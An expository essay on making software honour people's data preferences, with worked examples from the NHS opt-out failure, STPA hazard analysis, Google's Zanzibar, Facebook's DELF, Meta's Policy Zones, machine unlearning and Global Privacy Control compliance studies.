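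Sustrik goes too far in claiming that bureaucratic process is at heart a way to avoid responsibility, and the same essay contains much of the case against that claim. Checklists help pilots avoid mistakes, and procedures preserve lessons from cases that current staff never saw. Limiting personal blame can also help an organisation learn. In 1991 an air traffic controller at Los Angeles cleared a jet to land on a runway where another plane was waiting, and 35 people died. She told her supervisor what she thought had happened, and nobody punished her. Investigators could then examine the faulty radar, poor visibility and distracting duties that could have led her colleagues to make the same mistake.

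Fixed rules can also protect the people they apply to. If a clerk must remove every patient who has objected, a persuasive researcher cannot talk the clerk into making an exception. The credit card company's rule was a problem because the people using it could not correct a bad result, and applicants could not reach anyone who could. An organisation can keep its rules and still give someone the authority to correct bad results. It can also investigate failures without blame and still require a particular person to fix them.

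### Where the methods are missing

Research on building values into software has focused mostly on the stages before programming. *Operationalizing Human Values in Software Engineering* (Shahin, Hussain and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 51 published methods and sorted them by the kind of work they support, though some support more than one kind.

| Area of work | Number of methods |
|---|---|
| Finding and writing requirements | 33 |
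| Design | 15 |
| Implementation | 5 |
| Testing | 8 |
| Organising the team | 9 |

Programmers rely heavily on software tools, but only 14 of the methods came with one, including just four of the 32 meant to work for any value. Shahin and colleagues classed 29 of the methods as proposals, usually without solid validation, and only six of the publications examined what happened when people used a method in practice. They cite an earlier finding that the link between values in the design and values in the implementation is often broken.

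The survey counts methods published up to 2020 and doesn't measure how many hours companies spend on each stage. It also leaves out purely technical work on privacy and security and much of the research on fairness in machine learning, so it understates how much help testers can find for those values. Even so, the imbalance matches van de Poel's complaint that designers have studied how to choose values more than how to realise them. A team can find plenty of advice on interviewing patients about privacy, but much less on checking that the finished program does what the patients asked for.

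### An owner for the whole outcome

One remedy for divided responsibility is to name a person who answers for the outcome from the moment someone states a preference until the system has acted on it. For the opt-out, this person's duty would be to ensure that no release contains the data of a patient who objected. A duty to manage the objections database would be too narrow, because the database could work perfectly while objections failed to reach it. The organisation also has to give this person evidence about the outcome itself, access to the teams and suppliers involved, and the authority to stop a release.

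Sustrik describes a similar arrangement at Google, where the engineers who kept Gmail running were accountable to their managers for whether it worked but could choose their own procedures. HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, shows what can happen when nobody has a view of the whole project. The responsible agency had issued sixty contracts for it. By some estimates, only 1% of the people who wanted to enrol were able to in the first week after its 2013 launch. The agency recovered with help from a small team of technologists who could examine the code as well as the contracts.

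Neither story is a controlled test. The rescue team also had White House support, and people complain within minutes when a website or email service breaks, but may not complain at all when an objection is lost. An owner may also have the title without the authority, and one who can only send reminders mainly serves as someone for others to blame. Widder and Nafus cite research showing that people who "own" ethics programmes in technology companies have limited power to change anything.

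Giving several people the same power has its own risks. Leveson and Thomas warn in the *STPA Handbook* (2018) that two controllers in charge of the same process may each assume that the other is acting. A single chain of command makes everyone's duties clearer but can slow people down. One sensible compromise for data releases is to let several people stop a release but only the owner approve it.

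### Tracing a requirement to its test

An owner needs to know which pieces of work the outcome depends on. In *requirement tracing*, the team numbers each requirement and records which preference it serves, which component fulfils it and which test checks it. The team can then follow these links down from each preference to find requirements that nobody has built or tested, and up from each component to find those whose purpose nobody can explain. When a supplier changes its software, the team can also use the links to see what it needs to test again.

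A task description can include the reason for the task. In their survey, Shahin and colleagues describe a format for programmers' task descriptions: "As a <stakeholder>, I want <stakeholder need> in order to support <value>". A programmer told to add a code to the nightly file "so that patients can keep their records from researchers" may notice that the file omits certain patients. Another method in the survey traces statements in social networks' privacy policies to the settings available to users, and classifies each link as complete, partial or broken.

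A complete set of links can still give false confidence, because the linked tests may be inadequate. The three teams in the example could each link their task to a test and pass it while objections were lost between them. The requirement that no release contains an objector's data therefore needs its own test, which covers the whole route. Somebody also has to update the links whenever the system changes.

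### System-theoretic process analysis

Tracing helps a team check the requirements it has written, but not find the ones it has missed. *System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA) is a method for finding them. It builds on work by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, on accidents in which every component worked as specified. One example in the STPA handbook is the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors in the spacecraft's legs were meant to detect landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but the software requirements did not mention them, so the software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

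Leveson and Thomas divide the analysis into four steps:

1. List the losses that the people concerned want to avoid, and the states of the system that could lead to them, called hazards. Turn each hazard round to get a constraint that the system must satisfy.
2. Draw the *control structure*, which shows who or what can direct each part of the system and what feedback comes back. A controller may be a person, an organisation or a program.
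3. For each action a controller can take, ask when it would be unsafe to omit it, to take it, to take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Work out why each unsafe action might occur, and write requirements that prevent it or limit the damage.

The analyst has to state the circumstances in which an action is unsafe. For example, releasing data is NHS Digital's job and becomes unsafe only when the file includes someone who objected. The analyst also has to consider what information each controller acts on, because a controller with a wrong picture of the situation can follow its rules correctly and still make a harmful decision.

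### The method applied to the opt-out

The main loss to prevent is someone using a patient's confidential information for a purpose the patient refused. A second is a patient missing care because the objection is applied too broadly, as could have happened with screening invitations under the 2014 version. The corresponding hazards are releasing an objector's data and blocking data needed for the patient's own care.

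Several controllers can cause or prevent these hazards. The health minister sets the policy and grants exemptions. NHS Digital manages the contract with TPP and releases the data. TPP changes SystmOne, GP practices record objections in it, and SystmOne sends them on. A drawing of this structure would show that important feedback was missing. NHS Digital had no independent count of the objections practices had recorded, and patients could not see whether their own had arrived.

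An analyst could derive requirements such as these:

| Controller and action | Unsafe case | Resulting requirement |
|---|---|---|
| GP practice records an objection | It uses the old code after October 2018, when the code no longer has any effect | SystmOne must reject the old code and direct the user to the national opt-out |
| SystmOne sends an objection | It omits one that a practice has recorded | NHS Digital must compare the objections it holds with those in practices' records |
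| TPP issues a new version of SystmOne | Nobody has checked that it still sends objections | A test objection must reach NHS Digital before practices receive the new version |
| NHS Digital releases data | Its list of objections is incomplete | Staff must not release data until they have explained any mismatch |
| NHS Digital removes objectors' data | It does so after the file has gone out | Removal must come before release and use an up-to-date list |
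| NHS Digital keeps an objection in force | It stops when the patient changes practice | The objection must last until the patient withdraws it |
| NHS Digital blocks a use of data | The patient needs that use for a screening invitation | The policy must say which uses the objection covers, and clinicians must review the list |

The fourth step is to improve these requirements by looking for causes. NHS Digital might release data with an incomplete list because of a coding error, a rejected message or a mistake when two practices merge. A comparison with practices' records would reveal the gap in every case, so nobody has to predict the particular cause. But the data for the comparison must come by a separate route. If the faulty code also produced the practices' list, the same objections would be missing from both. Staff should also compare individual entries, because one lost objection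 and one added by mistake would leave the total unchanged. In 2018 the gap was so large that even the totals would have revealed it.

TPP would have to supply the data for this comparison, and NHS Digital would have to require TPP to do so in the contract and delay releases when the lists disagreed. No programmer working on one component could arrange that, so someone with the authority to act on the analysis still has to own it.

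### How well the analysis works

Analysts can easily find the right requirements for a failure that has already happened, so a better test is whether they can find a fault they do not know about. Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases where analysts had not been told about a real accident, only STPA identified its cause. These are strong claims from the people who developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would carry more weight.

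The method also takes skill. *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) reports that a more formal version of the fourth step makes the results more repeatable and often reveals previously unknown flaws. Its extra steps and rules take longer to teach. A small team with a simple product may get most of the benefit by drawing the control structure and looking for missing feedback. Leveson and Thomas say this can be enough to make some flaws obvious.

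Google has adopted the approach for large software services to deal with failures that arise from interactions between components (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024, *The Evolution of SRE at Google*). Before a 2021 outage, a program that adjusted computing quotas received wrong figures for how much a service was using and set its quota far too low. The cut took effect only weeks later, so there was time to prevent the outage if anyone had noticed the error. As with the missing objections, the fault lay in information that a controller relied on. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus were still teaching the method at a workshop in March 2026, using software outages as examples (*STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, 2026). Google's continued use suggests that its engineers find the method worthwhile, though it does not show how many outages they have avoided.

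Reliability is also an easier goal than many human preferences, because nearly everyone at Google agrees that an outage is a loss. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders, who may be managers, regulators or customers, define the losses. An analysis of the 2014 opt-out would probably have caught the threat to screening invitations only if a participant had known which data the invitations depended on.

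## Applying a preference to every copy of the data

By the time a patient's objection reaches NHS Digital, staff may already have copied the patient's record into a research extract, a backup and a table of statistics. Updating the register of objections does not change any of these. Google and Meta, which owns Facebook, have the same problem on a far larger scale and have described their solutions in detail.

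### Why a change takes time to spread

Operators keep many copies of data because a nearby server responds faster than a distant one, and a second copy is still available when the first machine breaks. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Google Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other services. In one week of December 2018, it handled up to 4.2 million permission checks per second but only about 25,000 changes per second. Google therefore makes checks fast by keeping full copies of the data in more than 30 places, and every change has to reach all of them.

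A change can arrive late for several reasons. A *cache*, which stores recent answers for reuse, may keep returning an old answer until it expires. A *queue* holds jobs for later, so a program may list patients for an extract on Monday but run the extract on Tuesday, after one of them has objected. The network may delay or lose a message, and a machine that was switched off when the change went out may restart with its old data.

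Many databases guarantee only *eventual consistency*, which means that if people stop making changes and the copies exchange enough messages, all the copies end up with the same value. Kleppmann (2015), in *A Critique of the CAP Theorem*, points out that it is unclear how much communication is enough. The guarantee has no deadline, so an operator that relies on it cannot tell a patient when an objection will apply to every copy.

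### The CAP theorem

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed that a distributed system has to trade off consistency, availability and partition tolerance, which gave the *CAP theorem* its name. Gilbert and Lynch (2012), in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, define the terms as follows:

- *Consistency* means that each read or write appears to happen at a single instant between the request and the response, so users get the answers that one central server would give.
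- *Availability* means that every request eventually gets a response.
- A *partition* splits the servers into groups that cannot exchange messages, and a partition-tolerant system has to cope with this.

The theorem is that if the network can lose messages, no service that lets users read and write even one shared value can guarantee both consistency and availability.

To prove this, suppose one server records a patient's latest choice but loses its connection to a second server before sending the choice on. A researcher then asks the second server whether the patient allows the use of their data. The second server has received the same messages whether the patient chose "allow" or "refuse", and waiting will not help while the connection is down. It must either answer and risk being wrong or not answer.

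Kleppmann explains that it is misleading to summarise the theorem as "pick any two" of the three properties, as people often do, because partition tolerance is an assumption about which faults can happen. Most networks fail sooner or later, so designers can rarely opt out of it. Gilbert and Lynch add that slow messages cause the same trouble as lost ones. If messages can take any length of time, a server cannot tell a slow connection from a broken one, so a service that always answers may sometimes give an old answer even when nothing has failed.

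The theorem also uses "available" in an unusual sense, to mean that every working server eventually answers, even if it is cut off from the rest. A service that takes a week to reply can therefore count as available, while one that almost never goes down may not. When a server cannot confirm that its copy of a preference is current, it can either refuse to act or act on the last preference it has, and the operator has to decide which.

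The better choice depends on which mistake does more harm. A research extract can usually wait a day, so the server should refuse the request. A doctor treating an unconscious patient cannot wait, and the opt-out does not cover the patient's own care, so the server should supply the record it has. Gilbert and Lynch describe systems that make different choices in different parts, and a health service would need to do the same.

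The theorem does not explain the loss of the 150,000 objections, because SystmOne never sent them to NHS Digital. Even with perfect communication between them, NHS Digital's servers could all have held the same incorrect records.

### The new enemy problem

Old permissions are especially dangerous when someone relies on a change they have just made. Suppose Alice removes Bob from a shared folder and then asks Charlie to put new documents in it. The documents take their permissions from the folder, so Bob should never see them. But a server that has applied Charlie's change but not Alice's will let him read them. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

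| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Alice removes Bob from the folder |
| 10:00:04 | Charlie moves the new documents into it |
| 10:00:06 | Bob asks a distant server to open one, and the server's list of people with access dates from 9:59:58 |

If Alice phoned Charlie, no computer has a record that his action followed from hers. Zanzibar therefore orders changes by time. It stores permissions in Spanner, a Google database that timestamps every change and guarantees that if one change leads to another, the first has the lower timestamp. Each check uses a *snapshot*, which contains every permission change up to a chosen moment and none after it.

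This is enough to keep Bob out. In a snapshot from before 10:00:04, the new documents do not yet take their permissions from the folder, so Bob's old access to the folder does not let him read them. Any later snapshot includes his removal at 10:00:00.

Snapshots alone do not solve a second version of the problem, in which Charlie adds text to a document that Bob could previously read. Google Drive stores the text and Zanzibar stores the permissions, so a snapshot of permissions does not show which version of the text Bob is opening. Pang and colleagues connect the two with a token called a *zookie*:

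1. When Charlie saves the new text, Drive asks Zanzibar whether he may edit the document. Zanzibar checks the latest permissions and returns a token that encodes the time.
2. Drive stores the token with the new text.
3. When Bob tries to open the document, Drive sends the token to Zanzibar along with its question about Bob.
4. Zanzibar must answer from a snapshot at least as recent as the token. Alice removed Bob before Charlie saved the text, so the snapshot includes the removal.

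If the nearest server's data is older than the token, the server has to fetch newer data, which takes time. Zanzibar could avoid tokens by using the latest permissions for every check, but then servers around the world would have to coordinate each time. With tokens, most checks can use a nearby copy. Checks whose tokens were more than ten seconds old were about a hundred times as common as those with newer tokens. Even at the busiest point of the week, half of these older-token checks finished within about 3 milliseconds and 99% within about 20. Checks with newer tokens often had to contact another region, so Google counted them as failures only after 15 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for the others.

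By this measure, Zanzibar answered more than 99.999% of valid requests over three years, so Google gave up little availability to get the order right. Other developers have adopted the design. OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*, updated in August 2026, presents it as the pattern for that project's permission software.

The token prevents old permissions from being applied to new text, but Bob may still be able to open the earlier version of the document for a few more seconds, because that version's token dates from before his removal. An application can prevent this by requiring permissions at least as recent as Alice's change, but this makes checks slower. The protection also depends on each application storing and sending its tokens, and it doesn't extend to a copy that Bob downloaded the day before.

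### Deleting everything connected to a person

To honour a deletion request, an operator has to find every item it covers, including items nobody has viewed for years. A social network might store a photo in one database, its caption in another, and the likes and comments in a third. Deleting only the photo would leave a record of who liked it.

*DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020) describes Facebook's system for deleting linked data. Before using any type of data or any type of link between items, developers must declare it, and for each link they must say whether deleting one item should also delete the item it links to. When a user deletes an account, the photos they posted should be deleted too, so the link from account to photo is "deep". The link from an account to a photo the user only liked is "shallow", so DELF deletes the link but keeps the photo. DELF carries out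 the deletions these declarations require, retrying whenever a database fails.

Developers often forget to specify how data should be deleted if nothing reminds them. During a transition period in 2019, Instagram developers could create some types of link without saying how to delete them. They created 70 of these types and left out deletion for 56. When DELF required developers to specify deletion, they did, but a privacy engineer who reviewed 334 of these choices found eight mistakes. At that rate, Facebook's developers would make about two mistakes a day.

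DELF therefore checks the declarations. It rejects a new type of data if no route leads to its deletion, and 94 of 151 new types failed this check at least once before their developers fixed them. It also looks for patterns in stored data. For example, if a link and the photo it points to always appear at the same moment, the link is probably deep. Such rules identified the right choice for 74.8% of 4,000 types of link, and 95.0% of the answers they gave were correct. Both percentages are approximate because they measure agreement with the developers' own choices, which may be wrong.

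Between May 2018 and April 2019, DELF found 3,266 cases in which developers had not handled the deletion of a link. In one, developers had reused Facebook's mailbox for its new Dating service but had not updated the mailbox's deletion code. If DELF had not caught this before launch, all of people's private Dating messages would have remained after they deleted their Dating accounts.

Deleting too much is also a risk. In 2019 Instagram users were able to delete about 17,000 photos, some of them other people's, by sharing them in a discussion and then deleting the discussion. One engineer from the product team and one from DELF restored the photos in about ten days, using DELF's log of everything it deletes. A year earlier, before such logs covered the data involved, a bug had deleted hundreds of millions of videos. More than ten teams spent 70 days on the recovery, and some videos were permanently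 lost.

Because of those logs, deleted data still exists for a while. Facebook's policy allows 90 days for a deletion and up to another 90 for backups, so a photo may survive for about six months after its owner deletes it. Of about 12 billion deletions that finished on 31 July 2019, however, 86% took 45 seconds or less and nearly all took under 90 days, although these figures exclude deletions that were still stuck. In a separate test, DELF's safeguards made deletions take 29% longer with batched operations and 336% longer without batching.

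DELF works on databases where a program can look up and delete a single item. Many *data warehouses*, which store huge logs for analysis, do not allow this. Their operators can instead delete all data after a short time, anonymise it, or encrypt it with a separate key and later destroy the key, which makes every copy of the encrypted data unreadable.

### Following data after it changes form

Deletion rules do not cover a preference about use, such as "find me a partner with my religious views, but don't use my religion to personalise anything else". Facebook Dating makes this kind of promise. To keep it, Meta has to know where the information goes after a user enters it, including when a program turns it into data that no longer looks like a record of religion.

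A record of these movements is called *data lineage*. Meta (2025) builds it by analysing program code and by comparing samples of what enters and leaves running programs. If a user enters "Atheist" and the same word appears in a log, the system records a match with high confidence. If a program receives "Catholic" and "Christian" and outputs only a count of two, no text matches, so the system gives the connection low confidence. Developers or automated rules then decide whether the connection matters. Ruling out one dataset also rules out everything derived from it. This saves a lot of work, but one wrong decision can hide many later uses of the data.

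Lineage shows where data went but does not stop anyone from misusing it. Meta used to rely on lists of who could open each dataset and checks that developers wrote into their programs. Meta (2024) explains that these controls needed constant audits, because a person with permission to read a dataset could copy it into another one with looser rules. Meta replaced them with *Policy Zones*, which labels data and requires any new dataset to have restrictions at least as strict as those on the data it came from. If a program reads a table labelled as messaging data and tries to write the results to an unlabelled one, Policy Zones blocks the write. Engineers first run each new rule in a mode that only reports violations, so that they can fix existing programs before enforcing the rule.

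Applied strictly, this rule would label far too much. A program that reads a labelled table but uses nothing sensitive from it would still pass the label on, until much of the warehouse had the same restrictions. Engineers can therefore remove a label through *reclassification*, for example after an expert review or after adding enough random noise to hide any individual's contribution. As with the anonymised datasets in the NHS policy, someone has to decide when data has stopped being about a person, and Policy Zones will enforce that decision even if it is wrong.

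By July 2025, Policy Zones controlled access to millions of datasets and analysed tens of millions of data flows a day in Meta's warehouse, according to Meta (2025). Integrating it with the company's systems took years, and a complex requirement can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers. An early version needed too much computing power, and Meta made it ten times more efficient. Marsala (2025) adds in *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* that several designs that looked sound, including passing policies automatically from service to service and putting every check at a single point, had gaps that forced a redesign.

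None of these figures is an error rate, so they are weaker evidence of reliability than DELF's. Meta acknowledges gaps. Policy Zones can interpret requests written in SQL, the standard database language, but some programs in other languages are harder to follow, and Meta keeps their data physically separate. Policy Zones also has one version for the warehouse and another for live services, and Meta has a process to ensure that requirements in one are "eventually mirrored" in the other. The labels are also copies and can be out of date.

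The most recent account, Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026), covers the earlier step of deciding which data needs a label. A field called "age" may hold a person's age or the number of seconds before a cache entry expires. Labelling the cache field restricts harmless programs, while failing to label a person's age leaves it unprotected in every later step. Fixed rules now settle about 85% of these cases. A language model handles the rest, using roughly 400 times as much computing power, and people review uncertain cases and any new rule that could weaken protection.

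Meta found that overall accuracy was a poor measure of how well its classifiers found sensitive data. One classifier scored highly while labelling almost everything as non-sensitive, because sensitive fields were rare. If one field in a hundred is sensitive, a program that never finds any is right 99% of the time. Meta therefore also measures what share of each sensitive category the classifier finds.

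### Removing a person from a trained model

A database row has a location, so a program can find and delete it. Training an AI model spreads the effect of each record across many of the model's *parameters*, the numbers that determine its output, and every later training step builds on the result.

A model with one parameter is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and each training record moves it halfway towards the record's value. Alice's record is 8, and the next two are 4 and 6.

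| Training data | Start | After Alice's 8 | After 4 | After 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Alice | 0 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Without Alice | 0 | – | 2 | 4 |

Alice's record raised the parameter by 4, and the parameter ended at 5. Subtracting 4 gives 1, but in a model that had never seen her record, the parameter would be 4. The subtraction gives the wrong value because the later training steps started from a value that her record had already changed. The right correction is easy to work out in this example, but it is harder in a large model, where billions of parameters affect one another in complicated ways.

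The dependable solution is to retrain the model without Alice's data, but doing this for every request is too expensive. A developer can instead collect requests and retrain periodically. A developer can also divide the data into parts, train a separate model on each and combine their answers, so that a deletion requires retraining only one model. Each model then learns from less data, which may make it less accurate.

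Researchers have also developed *unlearning* methods, which adjust a trained model so that it no longer reproduces particular information, but these can hide the information without removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose after unlearning with methods designed to preserve general ability. When the team stored the parameters at lower precision, a common way to save memory, the figure rose to 83%. The methods had changed the parameters so little that rounding often cancelled the change. A developer who tested only the full-precision model would have thought that most of the information was gone.

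Labels can restrict how a model is used, but they cannot undo the effect of a person's data on it. In Meta's system, a spam filter trained on messaging data has the same label as the data, which restricts how staff can use the filter. Lineage can also show which models used a given dataset, so developers know which ones they may need to retrain. But Meta sometimes loads a stored model and continues training it on newer data. Deleting Alice's row from the new data would not remove what the stored model had already learned from the old data. An objection is therefore much easier to apply before training than afterwards.

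### Lookup, labels and expiry

An operator can store preferences centrally and check them before each use, as Zanzibar does, or attach them to the data as labels, as Policy Zones does. It can also set permissions to expire on a given date unless someone renews them.

| Mechanism | When a withdrawal takes effect | If the central service is unreachable | Common cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central lookup | At the next check, if that check uses recent data | The program must stop or use an old answer | A program that never makes the check |
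| Label on the data | When the new label reaches every copy and everything derived from it | The program can still read the label it has | A missing, wrong or outdated label |
| Expiring permission | When the current permission runs out, at the latest | Work stops once the permission expires | Automatic renewal from a wrong list |

Central lookup suits preferences that change often, such as who may open a document. Labels are more useful when programs transform data, because a table of daily totals no longer contains the names that a lookup would need. Policy Zones combines labels that identify the kind of data with a central file that lists the purposes allowed for each kind, so Meta can change those purposes without relabelling every dataset.

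Expiry is the only one of these mechanisms that sets a firm limit on how long an offline machine can act on a withdrawn permission. If permissions last an hour and the machine's clock is right, that limit is an hour. But a million datasets with hourly permissions would need 24 million renewals a day, and an outage in the renewal service could stop everyone's work.

Expiring permissions would have helped the 150,000 NHS patients only if each renewal had required asking them or their practices. If NHS Digital had automatically renewed permissions for everyone missing from its register of objections, it would have renewed these patients' permissions every time.

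### Wrong records and unknown paths

All these mechanisms enforce the preference as recorded, even if it is a mistake. If Alice removes the wrong Bob, Zanzibar will keep him out of her new documents worldwide. An operator can guard against such mistakes by showing people what it has recorded about them.

The mechanisms also work only on paths the operator knows about. DELF can delete along every link that developers have declared, but a developer may store someone's account number as an ordinary number, without declaring that it refers to a person. To find such cases, DELF regularly samples stored data for numbers that resemble account or photo identifiers and checks whether those accounts or photos still exist. If one no longer exists, the leftover number reveals an undeclared link, and engineers can repair the link and delete the remaining data.

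Such a scan finds the problem only after the operator has kept data it should have deleted, and only in databases the scan can read. It will not find a spreadsheet that an analyst saved on a laptop. Operators can reduce these copies by letting analysts work inside the controlled system and limiting what they can export. OpenSAFELY, for example, has researchers run their analyses without taking patients' records away.

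## Passing preferences between companies

Meta can block one of its own programs from copying labelled data into an unlabelled table, but it cannot do this in another company's data warehouse. When data passes between companies, the sender has to pass on the person's preference as a message, and the recipient has to act on it. Such a message is called a *preference signal* if other parties' systems can read it automatically. Most of the evidence about these signals comes from web advertising. In *SoK*, a survey of web tracking, Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues (2025) report that 92% of web pages include at least one tracker from a company other than the site's owner.

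### What a signal needs

A signal works only if the sender and the recipient understand it the same way. Something, usually the person's browser, has to send it, and the recipient needs software that can act on it. The recipient also needs a reason to comply, because it often earns money from the data, and somebody has to be able to tell when it refuses.

Three web signals have met these conditions to different degrees. The Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which the World Wide Web Consortium standardised in 2002, let websites describe their data practices in a form browsers could read. Do Not Track replaced P3P's elaborate vocabulary with a simple request from the browser not to be tracked. Global Privacy Control (GPC) is just as simple, but it invokes a legal right to opt out of the sale or sharing of personal data.

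| Requirement | P3P | Do Not Track | Global Privacy Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared meaning | A complex vocabulary of data practices | An opt-out from "tracking", which companies interpreted differently | An opt-out from sale and sharing, which state laws define |
| Sender | Websites, few of which took part | Browsers | Some browsers, and all of them in California from 2027 |
| Recipient able to act | Browsers that could read the descriptions | Websites that chose to build the software | Websites, which must also tell their advertising partners |
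| Reason to comply | No legal duty | A duty to disclose whether they complied, but not to comply | Opt-out laws in several US states |
| Way to detect refusal | Little beyond the site's own description | The site's own statement | Tests of the website, but not of its partners |

*Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes P3P's failure partly to its complexity. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure of both P3P and Do Not Track to a lack of enforcement. Do Not Track supports the enforcement explanation better than P3P does, because it was as simple as Global Privacy Control and differed mainly in having no law behind it.

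### One message from browser to advertiser

Suppose a Californian who has turned on GPC opens an article about a disease. Her choice should reach the advertisers in three steps:

1. Her browser adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its request for the page and sets a matching value that scripts on the page can read.
2. The website records that she has opted out and passes this on to the advertising companies whose code it includes. One format for this is the US Privacy String, which has four characters. The third becomes "Y" when a user opts out.
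3. Each advertising company reads the record and changes how it treats her data.

Often the browser sends no message. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, found that users of Chrome and Edge need an extension to send GPC. DuckDuckGo appeared to be the only iPhone browser with the setting, and the researchers found no mobile apps other than browsers that used it. Their memorandum accompanies a letter to state regulators from the US senator Ron Wyden (2026). The researchers estimate that 16% of American internet users have GPC, but they count all 50 million people with a supporting browser or extension as Americans who have turned it on.

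Even when the message arrives, the website may ignore it. California's attorney general alleged that the cosmetics retailer Sephora ignored GPC signals completely. Healthline, a health information site, allegedly told advertisers which articles people had read even after those people had opted out.

Other companies honour the signal only for people they believe live in a state that requires it. GPC does not include the person's location, so these companies guess it from the internet address of the device. Wyden objects that Californians keep their rights while they study or serve in the military elsewhere. A virtual private network (VPN), which replaces the user's address with that of another server, can also make someone at home appear to be in another state. People who care enough about privacy to turn on GPC are especially likely to use one. They may never learn that a site rejected their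 opt-out because of the VPN, since many sites display a notice only when they honour the signal.

Much of this behaviour depends on a few suppliers of *consent management platforms*, the software that handles privacy choices for many websites. Three of them told Wyden's office that they honour every signal regardless of location. Another, OneTrust, plans to notify users when it rejects a signal and to ask people where they live if they seem to be out of state.

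A website can also record the same choice inconsistently. In January 2024 the Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, withdrew the US Privacy String in favour of a longer format that covers several states' laws, and some sites used both. Hausladen and colleagues checked 100 sites by hand. Of the 54 with the old string, 25 changed it to an opt-out on receiving GPC. Of the 36 whose new string had a section that applied to California, only three made that change. An advertiser that read only the new format on these sites would have learned of very few opt-outs. The team chose the sites to test its software, so the figures don't describe the web as a whole.

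Even a recipient that reads the signal correctly may apply it to less than the sender expects. California's privacy act exempts customer financial records that a federal law already governs, but it covers tracking on a bank's website. *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (Xian, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of about 2,000 US banks. Of the banks with more than one policy, 55% said in their federal notice that they did not share data with third parties for marketing, but disclosed such sharing in another policy. A customer who sends GPC to one of these banks would struggle to tell what the signal had stopped.

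According to California's attorney general, Disney applied an opt-out only to the streaming service and device the customer used to send it, even when the customer had logged in and Disney knew about their other devices. Someone who opted out on a laptop could therefore still have their data shared when they watched on a television.

A person may also appear to withdraw the opt-out by accident. The web design firm Cloud Four describes a site that confirmed it had honoured the opt-out, then displayed a large "Accept All Cookies" button. The site did not explain what visitors who had already opted out should do with the button.

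The last step is the hardest to observe because it happens on the advertising company's own servers. Blocking the company's cookies in the browser can't reliably replace its cooperation. Safari and Firefox began to restrict third-party cookies between 2018 and 2020, and trackers responded by storing cookies in the name of the site being visited. Vekaria and colleagues report that nearly 90% of websites now set such tracking cookies, and that scripts from other companies create 96% of them.

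### What crawlers have measured

Researchers use crawlers, programs that visit large numbers of websites automatically, to measure compliance. For *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, Charatan and Birrell (2023) used computers in California to visit 25,000 popular sites every month from November 2022 to November 2023. They loaded each site with GPC off and then on, and counted it as honouring the signal if its US Privacy String changed to an opt-out. This method does not give a compliance rate, because many of the sites had no duty to comply or did not use the string.

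Charatan and Birrell compared the sites before and after California's revised privacy law took effect in January 2023. The number that respected GPC rose, but 24% of the sites that had offered an opt-out link before the change no longer offered any way to opt out. The revision had exempted some businesses by raising one of the law's thresholds from 50,000 consumers to 100,000. It also let sites that honoured automatic signals drop the link, so people whose browsers could not send a signal had no way to opt out on those sites.

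Hausladen and colleagues came closer to measuring a compliance rate by leaving out sites that showed no sign of selling or sharing data. In December 2023 they found 9,578 sites that used services likely to buy or collect personal information. About a third of these, 3,226, had at least one of four kinds of opt-out record that the crawler could read, and 44% of those registered the opt-out in every record they had. The rate was 43% in February 2024 and 45% in April. A 2022 test had found that only 12% of sites respected GPC. Compliance has probably improved since then, although the two studies used different sites and methods.

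A site that updated one record but not another counted as a failure, so some failures were partial. The other two thirds of the sites had no record to check. Some may have honoured the signal in another way, such as by not loading trackers, and others may have ignored it.

More recently, the auditing firm webXray found that most of the popular websites it tested still tracked users who had opted out, and it warned of possible "industrial-scale noncompliance with California requirements" (quoted in CalMatters, 2026). It also found that consent banners certified by Google did not stop Google from setting cookies after an opt-out. As Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* points out, webXray markets its product to lawyers looking for privacy violations, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. A cookie also doesn't prove that anyone sold the data.

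The crawlers' results could also be too favourable. If a website changes the third character of its string to "Y" but continues to sell the data, the crawler will still record a success. Hausladen and colleagues note that regulators have no way to audit what advertising networks do after an opt-out. Both teams connected from Californian addresses, so they could not measure how often sites reject residents who seem to be outside the state. A crawler that never logs in would also miss a failure like Disney's. Earlier research found that up to 14% of websites detect automated browsers, so some sites may treat crawlers differently from people.

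### What the law now requires

At least fifteen US states have passed laws that let residents opt out through a universal signal, according to the memorandum with Wyden's letter. The laws don't name GPC, but regulators in several states, including California, Colorado and Connecticut, recognise it. Most of the state privacy laws leave enforcement to the attorney general, typically with penalties of up to $7,500 per violation. None lets people sue a company for ignoring their signal.

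California has brought the best-known cases. Sephora settled for $1.2 million in 2022, Healthline for $1.55 million in 2025 and Disney for $2.75 million in February 2026. All three also agreed to process the signals properly. In September 2025, California, Colorado and Connecticut began jointly contacting businesses that appeared to be ignoring GPC and asking them to comply. In the Sephora and Healthline cases, investigators seem to have established the violations by sending their own signals. This is a sensible way to enforce the rule, because users can rarely tell when a site has ignored their signal.

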